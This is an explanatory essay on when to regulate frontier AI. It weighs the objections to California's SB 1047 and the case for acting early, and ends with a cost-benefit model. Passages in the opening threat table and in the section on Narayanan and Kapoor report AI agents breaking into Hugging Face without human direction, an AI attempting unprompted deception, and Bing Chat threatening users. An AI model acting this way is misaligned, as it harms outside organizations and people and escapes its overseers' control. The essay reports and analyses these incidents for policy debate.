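In this table, "shown in use" means that an AI system has done it successfully to real targets or real software. "Disputed" means that informed people disagree about the evidence, or that the best evidence conflicts. "Not shown" means only that there is no good public evidence of it yet.

| Threat | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Shown in use | Mythos Preview's results on major operating systems and browsers; the Hugging Face break-in |
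| Doing most of the work in a cyberattack that people direct | Shown in use | The attacks on about thirty organizations that Anthropic reported in 2025 |
| Breaking into an outside company without human direction | Shown in use | The Hugging Face break-in, with reduced safeguards |
| Taking over a whole company network that has no active defenders | Shown in tests | AISI's simulations |
| Trying to deceive real people without instructions to do so | Shown in tests | AISI's July 2026 incident; the most serious attempts failed |
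| Finding flaws much better than earlier models could | Disputed | More recorded flaws, but also more spending; one minor flaw in curl |
| A cyberattack with mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Not shown | No such result in any of the incidents above |
| Answering practical virology questions better than experts | Shown in tests | The Virology Capabilities Test |
| Helping someone with little training to make a known biological weapon | Disputed | No significant uplift in the 2025 trial; Anthropic's CB-1 judgments on newer models |
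| Replacing the rare experts needed for a new biological weapon | Not shown | Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.2, with which Mowshowitz agrees |
| Speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree | Disputed | METR's estimate of 1.9 times; Anthropic's decision that its threshold was not met |
| Escaping human control permanently | Not shown | People stopped the agents in both July 2026 incidents |

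## What are the objections to regulating systems that do not yet exist?

When California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, almost every row of that table would have been marked "not shown". Some objections to the bill relied on that and have since become weaker. Others are about how laws work and would apply even if everyone agreed that a model was dangerous.

The bill passed its final votes 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Opinion outside the legislature was more divided. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Among researchers, Bengio and colleagues called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. When Newsom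 vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with Li and other researchers.

### Rules written before the evidence will miss their target

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies by their spending, gave the most careful version of this objection. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the bill "simply premature". He argued that if legislators waited until the dangers were clearer, they could write a law against the most likely ones instead of "stabbing in the dark". He thought strong evidence would also push Congress to act, and that the federal government was better suited than a state to regulate AI. He disliked the precedent because he expected many other promising technologies to appear in the next decade, and legislators might regulate those on speculation too.

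Supporters of the bill replied that waiting for clear evidence would mean acting too late. According to Ball, that is right only if all of the following are true:

- Models leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause the catastrophes in the bill.
- Nobody controls those models properly. This could happen because developers publish the weights from the start, because companies that keep the weights private are careless, because open developers soon catch up, or because a hostile group builds its own model.
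- Governments remain indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happens.

Ball found the leap believable, since the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. He thought a loss of control was unlikely because companies can monitor how people use the models they host. He completely rejected the idea that governments would be indifferent. The federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and he thought it could use the Defense Production Act to seize an AI company's computers and "even the office furniture".

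Requiring several conditions at once makes a danger look small. If we invent chances of 50% for the leap, 40% for the loss of control and 20% for indifference, and assume they are independent, the combined chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%. But even governments that aren't indifferent can act too late if they are slower than the technology. If there is a 70% chance that a good law takes more than 18 months, using that figure instead of the 20% for indifference gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 14%.

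Events have since supported some parts of Ball's argument and weakened others. AI models became much better at hacking, though over about two years rather than in a single leap. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, as Ball would have expected. But OpenAI lost control of its own agents during a test, and Ball had considered only malicious users when he discussed careless companies. Open models also stayed closer to the frontier than he expected. He had predicted that DeepSeek would stop publishing its best model by the end of March 2026, and he acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was wrong.

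The government did react, as Ball predicted, but not with a well-aimed law. Without a formal process or specific legal authority, the White House refused to let Anthropic offer Mythos to more companies. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* concluded that "this is what happens in the absence of actual regulation." The executive order of June 2 stated that nothing in its section on testing authorized mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the administration imposed the export controls on Fable 5 with about 90 minutes' notice, by Ball's account. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering several bills.

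#### What Ball thinks now

Ball now wants Congress to pass a law. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (May 2026), he wrote that markets and lawsuits often deal badly with catastrophic risks and that "deliberate regulation is often necessary". He considered the White House's improvised control of models worse than President Biden's approach and much worse than California's and New York's transparency laws.

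Ball's plan has federal agencies test how well each new model finds software flaws. The government would delay a model's release only if it found flaws better than the best open model available anywhere. Ball doubts that CAISI could do this alone on a budget of less than $10 million, so private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, would check the companies' safety claims.

Ball's position has changed less than it seems. In 2024 he wrote that he would not necessarily be shocked if evidence of danger came soon. Just after the veto, he told the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was a good idea. His condition for acting has now been met, at least for cyberattacks.

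Ball also still thinks that overreacting could do more damage than doing too little. He doesn't want the government alone to decide who gets a tool for finding software flaws, because companies want to fix flaws in their software, while governments sometimes keep them secret so their spies can use them. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on its frontier AI policy, which gives him a stake in the rules he writes about.

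Other skeptics have changed their views. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, at first suggested that Anthropic was raising a false alarm about Mythos. By Ball's account, Sacks accepted within weeks that such models need a staggered release, although he also praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, writes that Mythos "altered the calculus".

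#### Would SB 1047 have missed?

Newsom's objection was more moderate than Ball's. In his veto message, he complained that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. A trajectory analysis is a study of where something is heading, so Newsom was asking for a better forecast, not for proof that dangerous models already existed.

Most of SB 1047 would have been hard to direct at the wrong dangers, because it let developers decide which dangers to address. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz describes its main requirement as having a safety policy, saying what it is and following it. If a new danger appeared, a developer could have changed its policy without waiting for the legislature.

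The bill's compute threshold was easier to get wrong, and it would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. But the bill did list cyberattacks among the harms, and its duties began before training. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the research model behind most of the July 2026 break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Ball now expects companies to increasingly make their most important decisions before any release, when such laws would not yet apply.

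The objection that there is no evidence of danger relied on models being weak. It is now out of date for cyberattacks, but still has some force for biological weapons. The concern that regulation might target the wrong things applies to each new generation of models, however dangerous the last one was.

### Hypothetical dangers crowd out present harms

In her letter to Wiener, Lofgren argued that SB 1047 neglected misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that a group of California Democrats in the House made the same complaint a week later.

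The strongest form of the objection is that legislative attention is limited. A legislature can pass only so many difficult laws in a year, and an AI company may prefer a hearing about future pandemics to one about a hiring tool that rejects women today. Even some people who want laws on both present and future harms accept part of this. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, criticize executives who talk only about distant risks while opposing meaningful rules now.

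Lofgren's evidence was weaker than her argument. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, and cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues on open models. That paper found the evidence incomplete, but incomplete evidence does not mean there was no risk.

Wiener replied that California's legislature considers bills one at a time, so nobody expects a single bill to cover everything. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he counted more than 50 AI bills at the start of the session and about 30 still under consideration. They included bills on sexual deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions about people. He added that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some of these bills.

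The veto message supports Wiener on this point. Newsom wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. The long argument about catastrophes had not stopped California from acting on present harms, though nobody can say what else the legislature might have done with the time.

Tokson and colleagues go further and argue that the same rules often help with both kinds of harm. Their main example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It can reveal both that a model produces abusive text and that it gives out dangerous information. They add that legislators can amend a law on present harms when a new threat appears, and that fear of catastrophe can win votes from people who care little about discrimination or privacy.

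People who want oversight of AI at every stage and for every serious harm would have gotten less from SB 1047 than they hoped, because the bill's tests concerned only critical harm. For example, testing whether a model can help make nerve gas would not show whether it also rates women's résumés lower than men's.

Crowding out is a greater danger when a bill on catastrophes also overrides other laws. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have suspended many state laws unrelated to catastrophes, which is why Bullock opposed it. People who care mostly about present harms have good reason to reject such a bargain. This objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act, because the state duties it would block concern catastrophic risk.

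AI cyberattacks could be called "hypothetical" when models were weak, but the word no longer fits. The objection that attention is limited would still hold if the threat were proven, but there would be less reason to put present harms first. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren asked for a federal framework based on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). A law on AI hacking would come much closer to meeting that test today than SB 1047 did in 2024.

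### Law should govern uses, not models

Newsom also complained that SB 1047 ignored whether an AI system was used in a "high-risk environment", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill would have covered a very large model that wrote party invitations but not a small one that controlled a dam.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest argument for focusing on how AI is used. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The criminal might use AI to read social media profiles, pick out likely victims and write a friendly message to each. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude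 that safety controls inside the model will either block many good uses or fail to stop the bad ones. They prefer email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

The release of Fable in June 2026 gave both objections some support. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball reports that users generally found its safeguards far too strict, and that within days officials learned of a way around some of them. Outsiders have not been able to say how serious this weakness was.

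But the phishing example favors this objection, because almost everyone who asks for a persuasive email has an innocent reason. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more contagious, so refusing such requests blocks fewer good uses. Some will be vaccine researchers, and a developer can check who they are before giving them access, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a person is using the model. The Hugging Face break-in happened while a company was testing its own agents, with no customer, product or high-risk environment involved. Under rules about uses, nobody would have had a duty to prevent it unless testing a model counts as a use. If it does, the rules would apply to developers after all.

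Sorting uses by risk is also difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labeling a whole field such as hiring or insurance "high-risk", because the tasks within it vary widely. In hiring, one program may select applicants for interviews while another only turns scanned forms into text. A law based on Newsom's criteria would have to distinguish between these uses.

They object to relying on the model to prevent misuse, but not to every duty on the companies that build models, and they explicitly make an exception for transparency requirements. A developer can publish its test results without guessing what each user intends.

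*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) restated the objection a month after the announcement of Mythos. Stout takes it as obvious that AI is risky, and asks "where the risk attaches" and whether a proposed rule applies at that point. The objection can therefore hold even when models are powerful, but it depends on people directing them and becomes weaker as models do more by themselves.

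### Early rules hurt open models and small firms

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z (2024)) wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken America's lead in AI. Lofgren wrote that the bill might also harm small companies it did not cover, which can use advanced models because bigger companies give them away. She argued that developers would stop publishing their models if they could be liable for what strangers did with copies. She pointed out that Meta had just decided not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there.

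Regulation can also favor the largest companies because many of its costs are fixed. A $2 million audit would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion run.

People on both sides misdescribed the bill, and some of their mistakes made it sound far more dangerous to small developers than it was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares several claims with the bill's text.

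| Who | Claim | What the bill provided |
|---|---|---|
| Several opponents | Developers had to prove that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from certainty; in the final version, "reasonable care" |
| Y Combinator, a start-up investor | Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows is false; the final bill had only civil liability for lying |
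| Fei-Fei Li | "Budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models | Duties for developers of models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The bill covered fine-tuning whatever it cost | The same $10 million minimum |
| Fei-Fei Li | The "kill switch" would make open models impossible | In the final version, a shutdown duty only for models under the developer's control |
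| Scott Wiener | The bill was already "clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model was public | In the June version, one clause had this limit and another did not |

Li's mistake about the kill switch was understandable, since she was reading the June version. Her claim about budding coders was simply wrong.

Lofgren's argument about open models is stronger. Brookings accepts that a jury might find it careless to publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, because people had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill would therefore have discouraged some releases, and small companies would have lost the use of those models, though ordinary negligence law might have discouraged the releases anyway.

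Whether that would be a drawback of the law or its purpose depends on how dangerous the models are. Lofgren conceded that the risks of publishing such models might justify the precaution, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She relied on a July 2024 report from a Commerce Department agency, which advised against restricting open models at that time and recommended monitoring them instead. This objection depends more openly than the others on present systems being weak. Ball has also become less enthusiastic about open models. In June 2026 he called himself a "spiritual supporter of open source" but described the economics and the national security realities as "pretty rough".

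Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would have protected the biggest companies. Their opposition does not disprove the claim, because a company can oppose a rule that hurts it even if the rule would hurt its rivals more, but it is better evidence than the theory alone.

In 2026 the large companies gained an advantage without any statute. Several had access to Mythos Preview while most small firms did not, and the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and federal agencies. This form of the objection becomes stronger as models become more dangerous, because access to them becomes more valuable.

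Lofgren also predicted that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. In June 2026 every business that relied on Fable lost it almost overnight, although no law required Anthropic to have a kill switch. A company that runs a model on its own computers can always turn it off, and a government can pressure the company to do so.

Ball compares this with how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines. The FDA can reject a drug only for reasons that Congress has specified, and it must explain its decision in writing and defend it if the company appeals. He wants similar limits on officials, though not an FDA for AI. A law with such limits could be safer than no law for a small business that depends on someone else's model.

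### Resilience works better than restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes, and to reject what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who has powerful AI. They argue that too many people already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, so the restrictions would have to become harsher every year. If the restrictions then failed, perhaps because someone stole a model's weights, a society that had relied on them would have no other protection.

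They recommend guarding against biological attacks by controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which would also stop an attacker who had never used AI. They want defenders to have the best AI tools against cyberattacks, since defenders can search their own systems for flaws before anyone attacks.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson challenged the view that AI is a normal technology, concluding in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that its risks make it an abnormal one. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their best evidence is the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. For years these tools have detected flaws on a scale that no person can match, and anyone could download them, including criminals. Defenders used them too, and software became safer.

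Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such changes can be painful. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers were able to bring down some of the largest websites. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might give attackers the advantage again for a time and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at "real risk". They also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they think it can gain only a few months because open models are so close behind.

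According to the essay, three features make a government action "extraordinary" and so harder to justify: it restricts people because of expected harm, it burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Actual measures differ considerably in which of these features they have.

| | Acts on expected harm | Burdens people other than wrongdoers | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
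|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | Yes | Yes, including a ban on some releases | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Lightly, through publishing and reporting duties | No |
| Testing under the June 2026 order | Yes | Only companies that volunteer | Partly, as an executive order |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | Mostly; officials knew of a gap in its safeguards | Yes, including all its users | Yes |

By this standard, an administration that opposed AI regulation took the most extraordinary measure of recent years. Narayanan and Kapoor put voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

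Delaying attackers' access to a capable model by a few months can help a lot if defenders use the time. Suppose a hospital needs a year to repair its software, and attackers would get the model eight months later if the model's developer restricted access. If the hospital starts work at once, it is exposed for four months instead of twelve. If it waits until attackers have the model, the restriction achieves nothing, so restricting access works only when combined with resilience. The hospital also needs to know that the danger is coming, and developers are usually the first to know.

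Narayanan and Kapoor also support measures that they expect to help however AI develops, including early warning systems, transparency, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers, and SB 53 requires incident reports. Their objections to restriction therefore apply to licenses and bans on release, but hardly to a law like SB 53.

They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. Building resilience takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an order to a single company takes only a decision by the president. A fair comparison must weigh the restrictions governments would actually impose against the resilience they would actually fund.

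The authors are less convincing about models that act against their developers' wishes. In 2025 they called catastrophic misbehavior of this kind the most speculative risk they discussed. They imagined a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and tries to steal them, and wrote that such conduct would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI's agents did something similar at Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that the intruders were its own agents. The authors can fairly point out that the behavior appeared in a test and that people stopped it. But the response was not immediate, and a more capable system could do far more in a week.

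*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy may be right even if their description of AI is wrong. It argues that AI's impact can be gradual at first without staying gradual, and that the more unusual AI is, the more important it is not to slow down defenders. Resilience against human attackers requires only that defenders keep up, however capable models become, but resilience against a model that acts by itself also requires that people be able to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the spread of open models, which they cautiously favor, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

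## What is the case for acting before the harm occurs?

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to stay ready to change course, which works only if governments can do so in time. Supporters of early laws doubt that they can. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the think tank Center for a New American Security, wrote in 2024 that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". He gave three reasons, quoted in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*: governments make policy more slowly than AI improves, a new system's abilities are hard to predict, and models spread fast.

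Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had made the first full statement of this case a year earlier. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would cover. With what later writers have added, the argument has five premises:

- A model can have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not expect or notice.
- Once a model's weights are public or stolen, nobody can take them back.
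- Some of the possible harms are irreversible.
- Legislatures need years to pass a major law.
- Regulators need years to become good at their job.

If all of these are true, a government that starts regulating only after a disaster will start too late. But passing a particular law now is justified only if that law would reduce the harm, and supporters tend to say less about that.

### Dangerous abilities can come as a surprise

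A language model's average error falls fairly smoothly as its developer uses more computing power, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that particular skills, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, can improve abruptly. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute this. Some tests give no credit for a nearly right answer, so steady improvement can look like a jump.

Even if a model improves gradually, an attacker's success rate may jump. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, like the one in AISI's simulated company network, and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes about 3% of its attempts. At 97% per step, it completes about 38%.

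A model can also become more dangerous after its release, because users fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. For example, researchers found that simply telling a model to reason step by step made it better at hard problems. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to give a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

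Events since 2023 have been less abrupt than this suggests, since AISI's tests showed models' hacking ability growing over time. But a law that takes three years to pass would be late even if a capability arrived when expected, so the case for acting early depends less on surprise than on how slowly governments act.

Developers sometimes act without proof. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle whether those safeguards were necessary. If they were unnecessary, the companies could remove them much faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

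### Some releases and some harms are permanent

In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without getting its weights. Two years after Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, other researchers published an open model of similar ability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

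No country can deal with the misuse of open models alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it a shared international concern because the risks cross borders, nobody can undo a release, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

IBM, which favors open development, argued in 2024 that many outside developers might be better at finding dangers than one company checking its own product. That may well be right, but finding a danger in a model that thousands of people have downloaded does not remove the model from their computers.

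A company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own machines. The permanence of a release is therefore a good reason for rules about publishing model weights and preventing their theft, but a much weaker reason for rules about a hosted chatbot.

Acting early matters more when a harm can't be undone. A company can usually restore its computers after an attack, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen or revive the people it kills. The size of the first accident also matters. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people, and a government can learn from the first serious AI accident in the same way if it is small. The case for acting beforehand is strongest for dangers whose first instance could be among the worst, such as an engineered pandemic.

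### Governments need time to pass laws and to learn

In August 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a federal license. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the largest models. Romney told Roll Call that Congress was unlikely to pass his proposal that year "because we move as slow as molasses". In early December 2026, Congress was still considering bills on the subject. States can be quicker. California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, although SB 53 was not drafted from scratch.

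IBM argued in 2024 that the United States needed no licensing system because courts could make developers and users pay for the harm they caused. Courts can do this without waiting for Congress. But Bengio and colleagues note that it may be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, or to divide the blame among a developer, the company that built a product on its model, and the user. A company also cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 billion causes $50 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most 2% of their losses, and the company had little financial reason before the accident to worry about the rest.

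Even after a law passes, somebody has to carry it out. Bullock makes this the center of a five-step argument:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the country will probably need serious regulation.
3. Only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional position to do most of that work.
4. An agency cannot build the necessary skill in days or even months.
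5. The government should therefore start building it now.

The events of June 2026 support the fourth step. In Bullock's account, the problem with Fable surprised the administration, which responded hastily and gave Anthropic no due process. According to Lawfare, officials also blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* suggests that the government may lack the staff to evaluate frontier models quickly enough. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, says such staff are hard to recruit because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their investments.

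Bullock's argument holds even if the danger is only possible, because acting on it costs little. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, more than ten times Ball's figure for its current budget. If the danger never came, the country would have spent $500 million over five years and would still have some useful experts.

However, the argument supports hiring engineers much more directly than it supports restricting companies. It also assumes the government will use its new skill well. Bullock admits that the commerce secretary, whose department would run the program, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock still thinks that even a badly run program would give a later administration legal powers to build on. A critic could reply that a later administration might misuse those powers.

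Anderljung and colleagues similarly limited their conclusion. They wanted governments to begin setting standards and collecting information in 2023, but thought that requiring licenses for the models of that time could burden developers more than the risk justified. They also warned that rules written too early might "risk ossification", meaning that they would become difficult to change before anyone knew enough to write them well.

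### Two dilemmas about timing

The technology scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, a government can change its direction cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The businesses that lost Fable overnight in June 2026 experienced on a small scale how expensive late control can be.

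Writers on AI more often discuss the evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may make a bad rule and one that waits for proof may act too late. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. A year later, Bengio and colleagues added that such measures might be harmful and might become entrenched. Their account is fairer, because laws are hard to change once people depend on them. For example, a company paid to carry out a badly designed audit will lobby to keep it.

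The two dilemmas overlap but have different remedies. Better tests would ease the evidence dilemma, but they would not help a government that fully understood the danger but whose economy already depended on the technology. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct later, and this applies to laws as well as technologies.

### How much evidence should a law need?

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen researchers published the statement *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The researchers included Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill, and Arvind Narayanan. The group wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They thought a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

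Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a government that waits for evidence may never get it. Companies hold much of the evidence and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. The absence of past accidents can be misleading too, as it was with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it exploded.

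Casper and colleagues add that industries, including tobacco and fossil fuels, have often asked for more research to delay regulation. They print a line from Lofgren's letter on SB 1047 next to one from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance proves little, because people with good reasons for doubt sound much like people with bad ones. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that the statement did not list. The ties are worth disclosing, but they don't make the researchers' argument wrong.

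More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. A process rule governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering large models with the government, reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers.

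They also explain why companies might not produce evidence of danger on their own. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since the documents may later be used against them in court. A company that never investigates a danger can honestly say it did not know about it. A duty to investigate and keep records removes that advantage.

SB 1047 contained both types of rule. Its requirements for a safety protocol, tests and audits were process rules, and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a substantive rule. Someone who fully accepted the 2024 statement could still have supported most of the bill.

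Casper and colleagues dismiss the burden of process rules too quickly. They describe the main drawback of a registration rule as some unnecessary paperwork, which they call "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration but less so for a yearly audit, which costs more and may falsely reassure the public if nobody knows how to audit a frontier model well.

The disagreement has since narrowed. In July 2025 all seventeen researchers and three others recommended that governments require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also wanted legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and they acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation.

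### A decision model

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement about timing depends on. Let:

- **p** be the chance that the danger arrives and does its harm before a later law could stop it,
- **e** be the share of that harm that an early law would prevent,
- **H** be the size of the harm,
- **C** be the cost of the early law,
- **q** be the chance that the early law contains a mistake that becomes entrenched, and
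- **K** be the cost of that mistake.

The early law prevents p × e × H of harm on average, and costs C plus q × K on average. A government should act early if

p × e × H > C + qK.

Suppose the harm would be $50 billion, and an early law costing $0.5 billion would prevent 20% of it, saving $10 billion if the danger comes. Ignoring mistakes, the law is worth passing if the probability of the harm, p, is more than 0.5 ÷ 10 = 5%. If there is also a 30% chance that the law entrenches a mistake costing $5 billion, its expected cost rises by $1.5 billion to $2 billion, and the break-even p rises to 20%. All of these figures are invented, and changing any one of them can change the break-even p substantially.

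| Figures | Saved if the danger comes (eH) | Expected cost (C + qK) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrenched mistake | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| With a possible mistake | $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| As above, but the law prevents only 5% of the harm | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | 80% |
| As above, but the harm is $500 billion and the law prevents 20% | $100 billion | $2 billion | 2% |
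| Harm of $50 billion; the law expires unless renewed, so a mistake costs $1 billion | $10 billion | $0.8 billion | 8% |
| Harm of $50 billion; the law also delays products worth $2 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | 40% |

People who argue about p may therefore disagree more about e. An American law does little about a model that a foreign company publishes, which lowers e regardless of how likely the disaster is. People can also easily overestimate p by using the chance that a dangerous capability appears instead of the chance of disaster. If a dangerous capability has a 40% chance of appearing and would lead to disaster one time in four, p is only 10%. Forecasts, if reliable, are one possible source for these numbers.

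The model can also compare laws. Suppose a light law, consisting mostly of reporting duties, would prevent only 4% of the harm, or $2 billion, at an expected cost of $0.1 billion, including mistakes. It breaks even when p is 5%. The stricter law, with its possible mistake, breaks even at 20% but doesn't beat the light law until p is about 24%. Between those two values of p, both laws are better than nothing, but the light one is better. Someone can therefore think the strict law would do some good on balance and still be right to oppose it.

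#### What the model leaves out

The basic formula most obviously omits the forgone benefits in the table's last row. They are hard to count because nobody sees the medicine that a delayed model would have helped discover. Anderljung and colleagues expect any compliance cost to slow innovation somewhat, but point out that the backlash from a disaster could slow it more.

The formula also leaves out what a government can learn by waiting, because it compares a law now with a law much later. Suppose p is 25%. By the formula, the strict law is worth passing now, since it saves $2.5 billion on average and costs $2 billion, a gain of $0.5 billion. Now suppose that the chance of harm is 5% in the next year and 20% after that, and that by the end of the year tests will show for certain whether the danger is coming. If the legislature waits, it loses the law's protection during that year, but it passes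 the law only if the danger is real. Waiting then has a 20% chance of saving $10 billion at a cost of $2 billion, which is worth 0.2 × $8 billion = $1.6 billion on average, more than three times as much as acting now.

That result depends on the legislature passing the law as soon as the tests come back. If it took three more years, the danger might arrive first, as Scharre fears. The result also depends on somebody running the tests. A government that waits a year without requiring anyone to look for the danger may learn nothing new about it, so the value of waiting can be an argument for a process rule.

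Finally, an early law may improve a later one. Regulators who have spent two years reading safety reports may write a stricter law more competently than a legislature starting from nothing. That benefit would lower the break-even p, and it is most of what Bullock wants from a federal law.

### Precaution as a principle

In the formula, a loss counts the same no matter who suffers it. Many people think this is wrong when a company profits from a product and the disaster would harm strangers who never agreed to the risk. A precautionary principle gives extra weight to avoiding such harm. Courts have their own rules about precaution, but the principle is also an ethical view and a guide to policy.

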